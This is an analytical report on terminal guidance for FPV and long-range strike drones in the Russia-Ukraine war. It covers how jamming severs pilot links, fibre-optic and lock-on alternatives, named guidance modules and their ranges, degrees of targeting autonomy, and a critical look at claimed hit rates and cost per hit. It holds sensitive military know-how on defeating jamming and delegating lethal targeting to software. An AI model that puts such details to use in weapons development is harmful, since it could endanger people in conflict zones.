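# Strike drones that finish an attack without a radio link: terminal guidance in the Russia-Ukraine war and the limits placed on it

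## How jamming cut the pilot's link, and the answers to it

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies through its forward camera. Russia and Ukraine both use it mainly as a single-use weapon. The pilot steers it into a vehicle, a dugout or a soldier, and its charge explodes. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) puts the charge at up to 1.5 kilograms and the materiel for one sortie at about $500. Jajcay is a former Slovak officer who served six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre that draws on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

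Nearly all of these drones were originally controlled by radio, which is easy to disrupt. Jamming floods the frequencies a drone uses so that control, video or satellite navigation fails. Since 2023 both sides have responded partly with terminal guidance, in which a camera, a small computer and software steer the drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot. The pilot may then be unable to call the drone back, so it matters what else limits where and when it can attack and what kinds of target it can hit. Most of the evidence on this comes from makers, soldiers and governments, who all stand to gain from how they present it.

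### How the link fails

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals. One carries commands from the pilot's controller to the drone, and without it he can't steer. The other carries video back to his goggles, and without it he can't see where the drone is going. The cheap models have no backup navigation. Jajcay's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so the pilot relied on his knowledge of the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator.

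The link can fail even without jamming. It needs a more or less clear line between the pilot's antenna and the drone, which the drone has at altitude but loses in the final dive as it drops behind trees, houses and folds in the ground. The picture then breaks up just when steering matters most. The height below which terrain blocks the signal is called the radio horizon, and it rises with distance; Jajcay puts operators up to 10 kilometres from the target. His team's workaround was to climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there, which works poorly for a doorway or the entrance to a cellar. Some targets were safe because they stood behind a hill. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist better known as Flash, says in RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* that Ukrainian troops used to drive forest roads safely because the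 trees blocked the signal to attacking drones.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *What is Drone Jamming and How Can it Be Countered?* explains that a jammer transmits a stronger signal on the drone's own frequency, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares the pilot's signal to a song from a loudspeaker. An opponent can drown it out with a bigger loudspeaker, or play a second rapper at the same speed so that nobody can follow either. Against analogue video, the aim is often just to blind the pilot. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russian jammers that fill the pilot's goggles with static and do not try to seize the drone.

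Jammers range from small sets mounted on vehicles or carried by infantry to large ones that deny a whole area. A set on the target itself is especially troublesome, since its signal grows stronger as the drone closes in while the pilot's grows weaker. In Jajcay's tally, enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of sorties, unannounced jamming by his own side about another 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent. This was one team in one of the hottest sectors, and his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, so the 31 percent figure should not be applied to the whole front. The commander of the Ukrainian drone unit Magyar's Birds also blamed the radio horizon and jamming for most failures, as Euromaidan Press' *They evolve* reported in April 2024.

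When jamming cuts the link, the drone's software determines what it does next. Many drones fall, while others keep flying or turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The Ukrainian maker Vyriy has added a mode that holds height and speed until the pilot regains contact. The company says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Vyriy adds cruise control to FPV drones to outsmart Russian jamming* that this takes the drone through a jammed stretch and lowers the risk of an uncontrolled crash. The mode helps on the way to the target but does little for a pilot who loses the picture 200 metres from a moving truck.

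### Other frequencies, a cable, or a computer on board

The cheapest answer is to move to frequencies that the enemy's jammers do not cover. In 2023 most FPV control links used two bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy finds, they ranged from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, and neither side had enough jammers to cover that whole range along the front. Digital links that hop between frequencies are harder still to jam. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine described Russian drones that sent video at 3.3 gigahertz instead of the usual 5.8, which put it out of reach of existing Ukrainian jammers until they caught up. That can take many months. Secret's unit waited ten or eleven months for twelve pieces of equipment when it needed about 150. Even on a frequency that is not jammed, the drone still drops below the radio horizon at the end of its flight. A second drone hovering in between can relay the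 signal to a lower altitude, but it is another aircraft to fly and possibly lose.

Fibre-optic cable removes both problems. The drone carries a spool of hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it and carries commands and video as light. There is no radio signal to jam or detect, and the pilot has a clear picture until impact, even inside a hangar or a basement. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing*, Beskrestnov documented the first Russian example, which carried 10 kilometres of cable, on 7 March 2024. 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber-optic cable* (2026) dates the first Russian use to 2023. Russia fielded such drones at scale from August 2024, in its own Kursk region, and Ukraine spent the following year trying to match it.

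The drawbacks of fibre-optic drones are mostly mechanical. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram, so the drone needs a bigger frame, stronger motors and a larger battery, which make it slower and easier to shoot down. The fibre snags on trees, and the drone cannot circle a target or double back without tangling it. Discarded fibre glints in the sun and can lead the enemy to the launch site. Jajcay estimates that in mid-2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. Cable has since become more expensive. Supply is also limited. A Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that fibre-optic drones make up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the line of contact. In the same article, Ihor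 Raikov, who heads the unmanned systems service of a National Guard brigade, said direct state deliveries meet at most about a third of units' demand.

Onboard terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after the radio link fails. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio and marks an object on the screen, which is called target lock, and the software steers the rest of the way. After that, jamming and the radio horizon matter little. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone loses its signal several times and still completes its attack on a locked target. The same article suggests that the method may be cheaper than cable, and the commander of Magyar's Birds called the extra cost modest. But Russian engineers turned to cable in 2024,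 The Kyiv Independent reports, partly because automatic targeting needed more expensive hardware and was often less reliable than a good pilot.

Price and reliability may well improve, but the loss of control is inherent in attacking without a link. A pilot flying by fibre-optic cable who sees at the last moment that the target is an ambulance can still steer away, provided the fibre holds. Once a drone has locked on and lost its link, the pilot cannot stop the attack and can only watch it, if the video still works.

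### From the Lancet to the quadcopter, 2023 to 2026

Russia's loitering munitions, explosive drones that can circle before they attack, came first. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, dates the first Russian use of machine vision to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The machine vision worked unevenly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle but then hits a pile of debris.

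Reports about FPV drones began that month. On 6 January Beskrestnov said he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with automatic target acquisition, and the Ukrainian fundraiser Serhii Sternenko later said the Russians had been working on the technology since at least February. In late March Sternenko published footage from Ukraine's 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades in which, he said, a drone hit a Russian tank after jamming had cut its link. He was raising 50 million hryvnias (about $1.2 million) for more than 1,300 such drones at the time. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* called the claims a bit overblown, with reason, because the tank was standing still and an autopilot that merely held the last course could have hit it. March 2024 is therefore the date of the first Ukrainian report, but it is less certain as the date of the first Ukrainian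 target lock.

Both armies then had trouble making the software work and, for a time, put their effort into cable-controlled drones instead. As late as May 2025, a Ukrainian maker who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. In early June, ISW concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting came into large-scale use on Ukrainian FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. If ISW was right about June, the spread on FPV drones came in the second half of 2025. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reported that by July 2026 Ukraine was using drones that home in semi-autonomously, such as the US-developed Hornet, in large numbers against supply lines. These drones have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres.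 Analysts counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the count does not show how many finished without a link.

Russia has done the same with the Geran, its version of the Iranian-designed Shahed long-range attack drone. A Ukrainian military intelligence specialist told The Kyiv Independent in autumn 2026 that software on some Gerans can guide them to a target the pilot selected even if jamming cuts the link. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov, by now a defence adviser, said that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv stop drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still get through.

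### Four degrees of delegation

People use "autonomous" both for a drone that holds its course for three seconds and for one that searches for targets on its own, so it is more useful to ask who picks the target and what limits the choice.

1. Piloted attack: the pilot picks the target and steers all the way to impact. Plain radio FPV drones and fibre-optic drones both work like this.
2. Locked attack: the pilot picks the target and the drone finishes the approach.
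3. Bounded search: a human sets an area and a target class, meaning a type of object such as a tank or a truck, and the drone picks the individual target within those bounds.
4. Unbounded search: the drone picks its target, and nobody has set any bound beyond the decision to launch.

Most of the well-described systems of 2026 use locked attack. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering weekly, found that pilots still fly the drones by hand and software steers the last part. A reporter for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) watched a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law that dozens of units already use. The pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, a red flash confirmed the lock, and he let go of the stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The software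 can take over for the last 500 metres, the distance at which the Ukrainian maker said in 2025 that FPV cameras recognised nothing.

Evidence for greater autonomy is much thinner. According to a Ukrainian specialist cited by ISW, a Russian drone seen in May 2025 in groups of two to six detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator approving the strike. ISW doesn't mention a search area or a list of permitted targets, so even if the account is right, the drone's search could be bounded or unbounded.

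The Lupynis already carries a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles. The firm's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of software can be used to fly towards a target or to choose one. His test chief insists that humans choose the targets. Examining a captured circuit board probably could not show whether he is right, since the difference may lie in a setting or in an order to the crew.

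### Three ways a limit can hold

A software limit is one that the drone's own program enforces. The drones that turn back when they lose their signal are a simple example, because their program does not let them continue without a link. Secret's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on and off, so that the drone flies back and forth over the same spot until it runs out of fuel. Running out of fuel is a physical limit, one set only by battery or fuel, range and sensors. A physical limit always stops the drone eventually, but it is crude because everything within range stays exposed until then.

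An ordered limit is a command to the crew. Air-defence crews around Kyiv may fire only within designated sectors, to protect civilians and friendly aircraft, according to The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews*. The crew enforces the sector, and nothing in that report suggests that the gun does. Soldiers can disregard such orders under pressure. On Jajcay's front, units tried to coordinate their jammers with friendly drone flights, but infantrymen who heard a drone overhead switched on their portable jammers without checking whose it was.

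Terminal guidance changes how effective each kind of limit is. An order can stop a crew from launching a drone or locking it onto a target. Once jamming has cut the link, a new order still reaches the crew, but the crew can't pass it to the drone. Only the drone's program or battery can then stop the attack.

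## How a locked drone flies the last stretch

Several Ukrainian firms sell terminal guidance modules for FPV drones, and their descriptions agree well enough to reconstruct how the drone flies from when the pilot stops steering until impact.

### From the cursor to the impact

The pilot first has to get within lock range, which is between 400 and 1,000 metres for most modules. If jamming cuts the link before that, the software has no target to fly to, as Euromaidan Press noted, citing the trade site Defense Express. A cruise mode like Vyriy's partly solves this problem. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module also has one, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

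The pilot then marks the target. On most systems the aiming mark sits in the middle of the screen, so he has to turn the whole drone towards the target. Vladyslav Piotrovsky, who runs the Ukrainian firm Dwarf Engineering, says in Mezha's *Ukrainian Dwarf Engineering presented a universal auto-guidance module for FPV drones* that his firm's drone holds its course in cruise mode while the pilot moves the mark around the screen. This lets the pilot aim without worrying that the drone will fall.

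After marking an object, the pilot still has to approve the lock before the attack starts, and the display changes when he does. The Ukrainian video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted shows this step in combat. At 56 seconds, a menu message shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of the target. Six seconds later it has a lock, and the word "Aim" on the screen changes to "Attacking". The video is good evidence for this sequence but weaker evidence that a drone keeps its lock when the signal is lost, because the signal losses come early, before the lock.

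From then on, the software finds the marked object in each camera frame, works out how far the drone is off course and corrects the steering. Because it repeats this frame after frame, the drone can follow a moving object. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likens this to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly, but doesn't understand the scene as an operator would.

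A locked drone also does little to select where on the target it hits. The Fourth Law says its software steers the drone to the centre of the target (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*). Defense Express observed that the system in the intercepted video could not pick out the weak points of a vehicle or fortification, which matters a good deal against armour.

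### Following pixels or recognising a truck

A drone can find the marked object in the next frame in two ways. The simpler one is to store the patch of the image under the cursor and search for the closest match. Abto Software's *AI-powered module for autonomous FPV last-mile navigation* describes a version that tracks how selected points shift between frames, and says it works even when the target has no clear outline. The matching method needs no training on particular targets, so a pilot can lock onto a doorway or the corner of a wall as easily as onto a tank.

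The patch only records how the target looked a moment ago. When a truck drives into the shade of a tree line, its shape stays the same, but its pixels darken and the match gets worse. If branches cover part of the truck, the patch becomes part truck and part tree. Smoke may hide the truck completely for a second or two, and another truck of the same colour nearby may match just as well. Even when nothing blocks the view, the target grows in the picture and the camera sees it from a different angle as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep refreshing the patch, and each refresh can take in a little background.

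FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a white paper from an American maker of thermal cameras and targeting software, says that modules costing $100 or less usually track by basic contrast and that clutter, cover or sharp manoeuvres easily disrupt them. FLIR has an obvious reason to say this because it sells a more expensive alternative. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells one of the cheap modules, told The Kyiv Independent much the same about pixel tracking. He said one of the biggest improvements in his software was the ability to recognise a target through shadows and tree lines.

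That ability, target recognition, comes from training a neural network on many pictures of, say, trucks, until it responds to features that trucks have in common and can find one again in poor light or half behind a hedge. Recognition needs more computing power than patch matching and a picture with enough detail. An engineer with the call sign Toni, from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, said that recognising people reliably would take better cameras, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays a report by Le Monde. Kate Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a related problem with the training material, because most of Ukraine's enormous amount of combat footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

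Recognition can also fail because it identifies a kind of object, and a column may contain eight of that kind. If the marked truck disappears behind a barn and a different truck comes out, a network trained only to find trucks may follow the second one. To prevent this, FLIR proposes re-identification, in which the software describes the individual object by its texture, shape and heat and uses that description to find it again. The company says an easy way for the pilot to teach the system a new target on the spot is still in development.

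Some systems also use recognition software before the lock. In April 2024 the volunteer engineers of Wild Hornets released test footage in which software outlined people in green and turned one outline red once tracking began. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System*, the pilot could probably still lock on by hand. By October 2026 a similar function was on sale. LB.ua's *TAF Industries і DOD Solution інтегрували ШІ-модуль у FPV-дрон Колібрі 10 Advance* (2026) describes a module called AURA AI that draws boxes around possible targets, sorts vehicles by type and waits for the pilot to confirm the attack. A TAF manager said it highlights targets the pilot might have missed. The pilot still decides, but the software now influences which targets he considers.

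### When the lock fails

When jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot can no longer control the drone, but its software still tracks the target. The software can also lose its lock on the target, even when the link is working perfectly. The worst case is losing both the link and the lock.

FLIR writes that a traditional pixel-lock drone commits to its approach "until impact or track loss", which leaves open what it does after track loss. It can continue on its last course, search the picture for the object again, return control to the pilot if the link works, or break off. Continuing will probably work if the drone is five metres from a parked tank, but probably not if it is 300 metres from a moving car. FLIR presents breaking off as an advance. Its newer system is meant to abandon the approach when tracking becomes too uncertain, then hold, reposition or attack again.

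Ukrainian makers have disclosed much less. In describing the main modules, they explain what the drone does when it loses the radio link, but not what it does when it loses its lock on the target. This gap is serious because, when nobody is in contact with the drone, its response to a lost lock determines whether it comes down in a field or flies at something else. The Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle in January 2024 but hit a pile of debris may have lost its lock, though the footage can't establish the cause.

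A test in western Ukraine, reported by the Kyiv Independent, shows some of what reacquiring a target can involve. A reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from several angles and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone, the D4, which was supposed to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and it strayed off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and it eventually recovered and circled over the right car. This counts as persistence in a test, but 20 minutes of searching with a blurred camera would be more worrying over a road with other traffic.

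### Underdog and the black S.U.V.

C. J. Chivers's *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) gives the fullest independent description of a lock on a moving target. Chivers watched a demonstration of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian firm NORDA Dynamics that attaches to other makers' drones. NORDA calls its target lock "pixel lock".

In the summer of 2025 the company had an S.U.V. drive along the edge of some fields. A test pilot named Janusz flew an unarmed drone to about 60 metres, with the car less than a mile away. He moved a square cursor over the car, and a stabilized close-up appeared in the corner of his screen. When he selected pixel lock, the word "ENGAGE" appeared on a red banner and crosshairs settled on the car. He took his hands off the controller. The drone went into a shallow dive and flew almost to the windshield of the moving car before Janusz took over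 again and banked away.

He repeated this from more than 150 metres up, and again overrode the software at the last moment. For the next half hour the driver manoeuvred to shake off the drone, but it closed in every time it was locked on. At one point Janusz turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the display briefly showed the option of a pixel lock on that too.

Chivers points out that the conditions were easy. It was daytime, the car was slow, no branches or power lines were in the way, and there was no other traffic for the software to confuse with the target. Two further limits follow from his description. The drone never hit anything, so the last few metres went untested. The software steered without help, but the overrides worked, so the radio link was intact, and nobody was jamming it. Chivers also describes a combat flight in which another drone, the Bumblebee, lost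 its link during its dive and still struck the building its crew had chosen.

Other makers also offer an override. Pilots using Dwarf Engineering's module can move the aiming point during the approach or cancel the attack at the last moment. Kyiv Post reported that the manufacturer TAF announced its own module in June 2025 that could abort an attack in mid-flight, though it isn't clear whether the pilot or the software would make that decision. A pilot's override requires a working command link, which tends to fail during the final approach, the part of the flight the module is meant for.

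Underdog's lock range grew from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 metres in the fifth version by summer 2025. The second figure seems to conflict with a Ukrainian maker's statement in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Part of the explanation may be that software can follow a patch of the picture without recognising what it shows. With the same camera, though, a truck at 2,000 metres covers one twenty-fifth of the picture area it covers at 400, which leaves far fewer pixels to follow and still limits the range. The demonstration doesn't confirm the 2,000-metre figure, because the car was always closer than that when the test began.

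NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025, according to Chivers. Its chief executive, Nazar Bihun, called Underdog the most widely used system of its kind in the combat zone, but DroneXL (2025) reported his claim without giving figures to support it.

### TFL-1 and the five-step plan

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 does much the same job over a shorter advertised range. In 2025 it took over for the last 400 to 500 metres and cost $50 to $100. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes three colour-coded modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI guidance, and blue, which adds a neural network tuned for armoured targets. The red flash in the test that NPR watched probably indicated AI guidance. Інше ТВ describes the blue mode more loosely, as one for military vehicles and equipment.

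The camera can cost far more than the guidance. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a price of 20,500 hryvnias (about $480) for the company's own Lupynis drone with TFL-1. 24 Канал's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ* lists a night version with a thermal camera at 48,000 hryvnias. Since recognition depends on a good picture, the camera's price may limit the cheapest drones more than the software's.

In July 2026 the company announced a deal with TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, to put TFL-1 on TAF's mass-produced Kolibri 10 Advance. The pilot can lock onto a target up to a kilometre away and shift the aiming point until the link fails, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*. DroneXL stressed that a human still finds the target and decides to strike, and that nobody has claimed this drone finds and attacks targets on its own.

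The ranges that makers advertise for these modules vary a good deal, partly because they don't all say what size of target they mean:

| Module | Claimed lock range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| TAF's own module, June 2025 | 500 m for a still target, 150 m for a moving one | Kyiv Post |
| Dwarf Engineering's module, 2025 | 400–800 m | Mezha |
| Underdog, summer 2025 | 2,000 m | The New York Times |
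| TFL-1 on the night Lupynis, 2026 | 50–800 m | 24 Канал |
| TFL-1 on the Kolibri, July 2026 | up to 1,000 m, for targets of at least one square metre moving at up to 80 km/h | 24 Канал |

TAF's choices also show how interchangeable the software has become. It announced its own module in 2025, adopted TFL-1 in July 2026 and by October was selling the same Kolibri with AURA AI. TFL-1 is also used on other firms' drones. *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* describes one built around a mortar round. So you can't tell from a drone's model what its software will attack or when it will abandon an attack.

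TFL-1 is the first step of a public plan. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the steps in this order:

1. Terminal guidance for the last stretch.
2. Autonomous bombing.
3. Autonomous search and destroy.
4. Full navigation without satellite signals.
5. Autonomous take-off and landing.

The second step reached the market in 2025 as TFL-2. The operator still designates the target. The module tracks it, calculates when to release the bomb and then returns control so the operator can fly the drone home. The third step is the big change, because the drone would look for targets itself and the software could choose them instead of the operator. The last two steps would let the drone operate in more places with less help, but they don't in themselves change who picks the target.

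It is hard to tell how close the company is to step three. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years, and that autonomous systems might perform certain standardised missions alone in five to ten. The numbered steps may also be a poor guide to timing. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interviewed about drone autonomy describes navigation, detection, tracking and the decision to attack as separate components that developers are working on in parallel. If so, much of step three could exist in pieces before anyone sells it as a product. The interviewee says a human should make the final decision to strike, but declines to comment on whether full autonomy will arrive by the end of 2026.

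### What a demonstration can prove

A successful demonstration proves that the mechanism worked at least once in that day's conditions. Chivers's account is strong evidence for the basic claim that a small drone can follow a moving car without a pilot steering, because he is an outside witness who watched repeated attempts over half an hour.

Footage released by a maker is weaker evidence. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* makes clear that The Fourth Law itself supplied the combat video it published in July 2025. Genuine clips of successful strikes can show that soldiers use the module, but not how many attempts failed, and a company raising money has little reason to include the failures.

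A reported "hit" can be a near miss. Militarnyi's *Dwarf Engineering Presents Narsil Drone Homing Module* relays the company's account of a 2025 trial in which its drones hit a stationary and a moving target. For the moving target, the team used a borrowed drone that had been fitted with the module the night before and not properly calibrated. The developers said that on the second attempt it struck the ground about 40 centimetres from the wheel of a ground robot. That is respectable for a hasty installation, and a warhead might well have disabled the robot at that distance.

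NORDA's own experience is the best reason for caution. Bihun told ITKeyMedia that his team spent eight months making constant repairs between the first samples it thought were ready and a module fit for production, and that many of the faults found at the front could not be reproduced in a lab. A demonstration in an open field might have looked about as good at the start of those eight months as at the end.

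Demonstrations reveal least about the risk of a drone locking onto the wrong object. When the target is a single car in an empty field, the software has nothing else to drift onto. To measure that risk, testers would have to fly many runs against a marked vehicle among similar ones, with cover, smoke and a jammed link, and publish a count of what the drone flew at each time. 24 Канал notes that the Kolibri's makers haven't explained how they tested their claim of two to four times as many successful missions.

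## What the reported hit rates can and cannot show

The best-known claim is that terminal guidance raises an FPV drone's hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Officials, researchers and makers have given other figures, nearly all of which suggest a large gain. None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and many originate with people who sell or promote the guidance. The only combat count that gives both attempts and hits shows a lower rate, with about half of 20 strikes hitting.

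### Where the figures come from

The figure of 80 percent began as a forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones*). Makers were still developing the lock-on function at the time.

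The reported jump in hit rates from 10–20 to 70–80 percent comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kate Bondar published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. She relies on the agreement of several interviewees from different military organisations and companies. Their opinion is informed, but it comes partly from sellers and isn't backed by a count of flights. Few such drones were flying, either. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, though Bondar said in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the real total might be much higher.

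CSIS also summarises the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of its own range of unguided success rates. A rise from 20 to 70 or 80 percent is that large, but a rise from 15 to 75 percent is fivefold and one from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold. The starting rate is uncertain too. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Eight months earlier, Makarchuk had given that higher range for most units. Jamming may have become worse in the meantime, or the two sources may have counted differently.

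The Fourth Law states its results as multipliers. Litnarovych reported that in July 2025 the company claimed two to five times as many successful missions for 10 to 20 percent more money. By September the claim was two to four times for 10 percent more, according to Hubina (2025) in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*. Smith (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* that the makers of the UB60D also claimed two to four times in April 2026, and the makers of the Kolibri did the same in July. An identical multiplier for three different drones looks more like one estimate repeated than three measurements. The multiplier also can't hold for every unit. A unit that already hits with 43 percent of its drones could improve by a factor of 2.3 at most, and a fivefold gain is possible only for a unit that starts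 at 20 percent or below.

The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told The Kyiv Independent that the hit rate of one brigade using his products had risen from 20 to 80 percent. The results were preliminary, and the article does not give the number of flights.

Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* repeats the most useful figures, which are small counts that Le Monde collected from soldiers. One front-line unit tested TFL-1 and hit its targets with all of the first ten launches, including some targets in places the radio signal couldn't reach. The 412th Nemesis brigade then used the module in combat, and a pilot with the call sign Jazz said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Ten hits in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27 and 73 percent. If the true rate were 80 percent, the chance of ten or fewer hits would be only about three in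 a thousand. The brigade was new to the module and may have improved, but its early results don't support a rate of 80 percent.

Independent checks are scarce. Defence Matters, reporting on the launch of the TFL-1 version of the Vyriy-10, noted that nobody had published independent test data. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) still described the Kolibri's figures as manufacturers' claims.

Official totals for the whole war don't separate guided drones from the rest, so they can't show how often guided drones hit. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced 819,737 video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. For May 2026, Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi* (2026) quotes the commander-in-chief's figure of nearly 180,000 verified targets struck. Dividing the 2025 total by Molloy's figure of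 more than 200,000 drones used a month gives about one strike for every three drones, but this isn't a hit rate, because a bomber drone can strike many times.

### Drones per hit and cost per hit

If 15 percent of drones hit, each hit takes an average of 100/15, or about 6.7, drones. At 75 percent, the average falls to about 1.3. These figures fit fairly well with CSIS's own statement that guided units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine drones per hit corresponds to a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 percent.

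The cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by *p*. The table uses Jajcay's figure of about $500 for one sortie and adds 10 percent for guidance. The upper pair of rows uses the midpoints of CSIS's two ranges. The lower pair compares the 43 percent that Jajcay's team achieved without guidance to the first combat results from Nemesis.

| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Price per drone | Cost per hit |
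|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, CSIS | 15% | 6.7 | $500 | $3,333 |
| Guided, CSIS | 75% | 1.3 | $550 | $733 |
| Unguided, Jajcay's team | 43% | 2.3 | $500 | $1,163 |
| Guided, Nemesis | 50% | 2.0 | $550 | $1,100 |

Guidance cuts the cost of a hit by 78 percent on CSIS's figures and by 5 percent on the figures for Jajcay's team and Nemesis. The difference shows how much the estimated saving depends on the figures used. The 5 percent is not a measured effect of guidance, because Jajcay's team and Nemesis fought in different places at different times.

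However, the module is cheap enough that a small rise in the hit rate would pay for it. At a 10 percent higher price per drone, a unit that hits with 15 percent of its drones breaks even at 16.5 percent, and a unit that hits with 43 percent breaks even at about 47 percent. An army could therefore reasonably buy TFL-1 for every drone even if it believed very little of the advertising.

Targets also differ in ways that an average hit rate doesn't show. Suppose half the targets have a strong jammer, so that each drone has a 5 percent chance of hitting, and half have a weak one, so that it has a 25 percent chance. The average chance is 15 percent. Dividing 1 by that average gives about 6.7 drones per target, but a crew that keeps launching until it hits will need an average of 20 drones for each target with a strong jammer and four for each of the others, or 12 per target overall. If guidance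 mainly helps against strong jammers, its value in such attacks could be greater than an estimate based on the average hit rate.

The same figures can also lead to overestimates. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, from which Breaking Defense calculated "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest hit as often as before, total hits rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

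### What counts as a hit, and which flights count

Jajcay's log can yield several honest hit rates, depending on which outcomes and missions are counted. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone reached the intended target and its charge exploded, which happened in 43 percent of sorties. In about another 10 percent, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. A maker of guidance software could fairly count those too, since the guidance worked, and report 53 percent. Including missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. The 43 and 53 percent figures cover only sorties flown, so they leave out the quarter of drones that had faults and couldn't take off.

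A hit may also achieve very little. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. CSIS's interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a tank or trench was likely to be hit, but not necessarily at its weakest point. A skilled pilot who aims for the thin armour at the back of a turret may miss more often than the software and still destroy more tanks.

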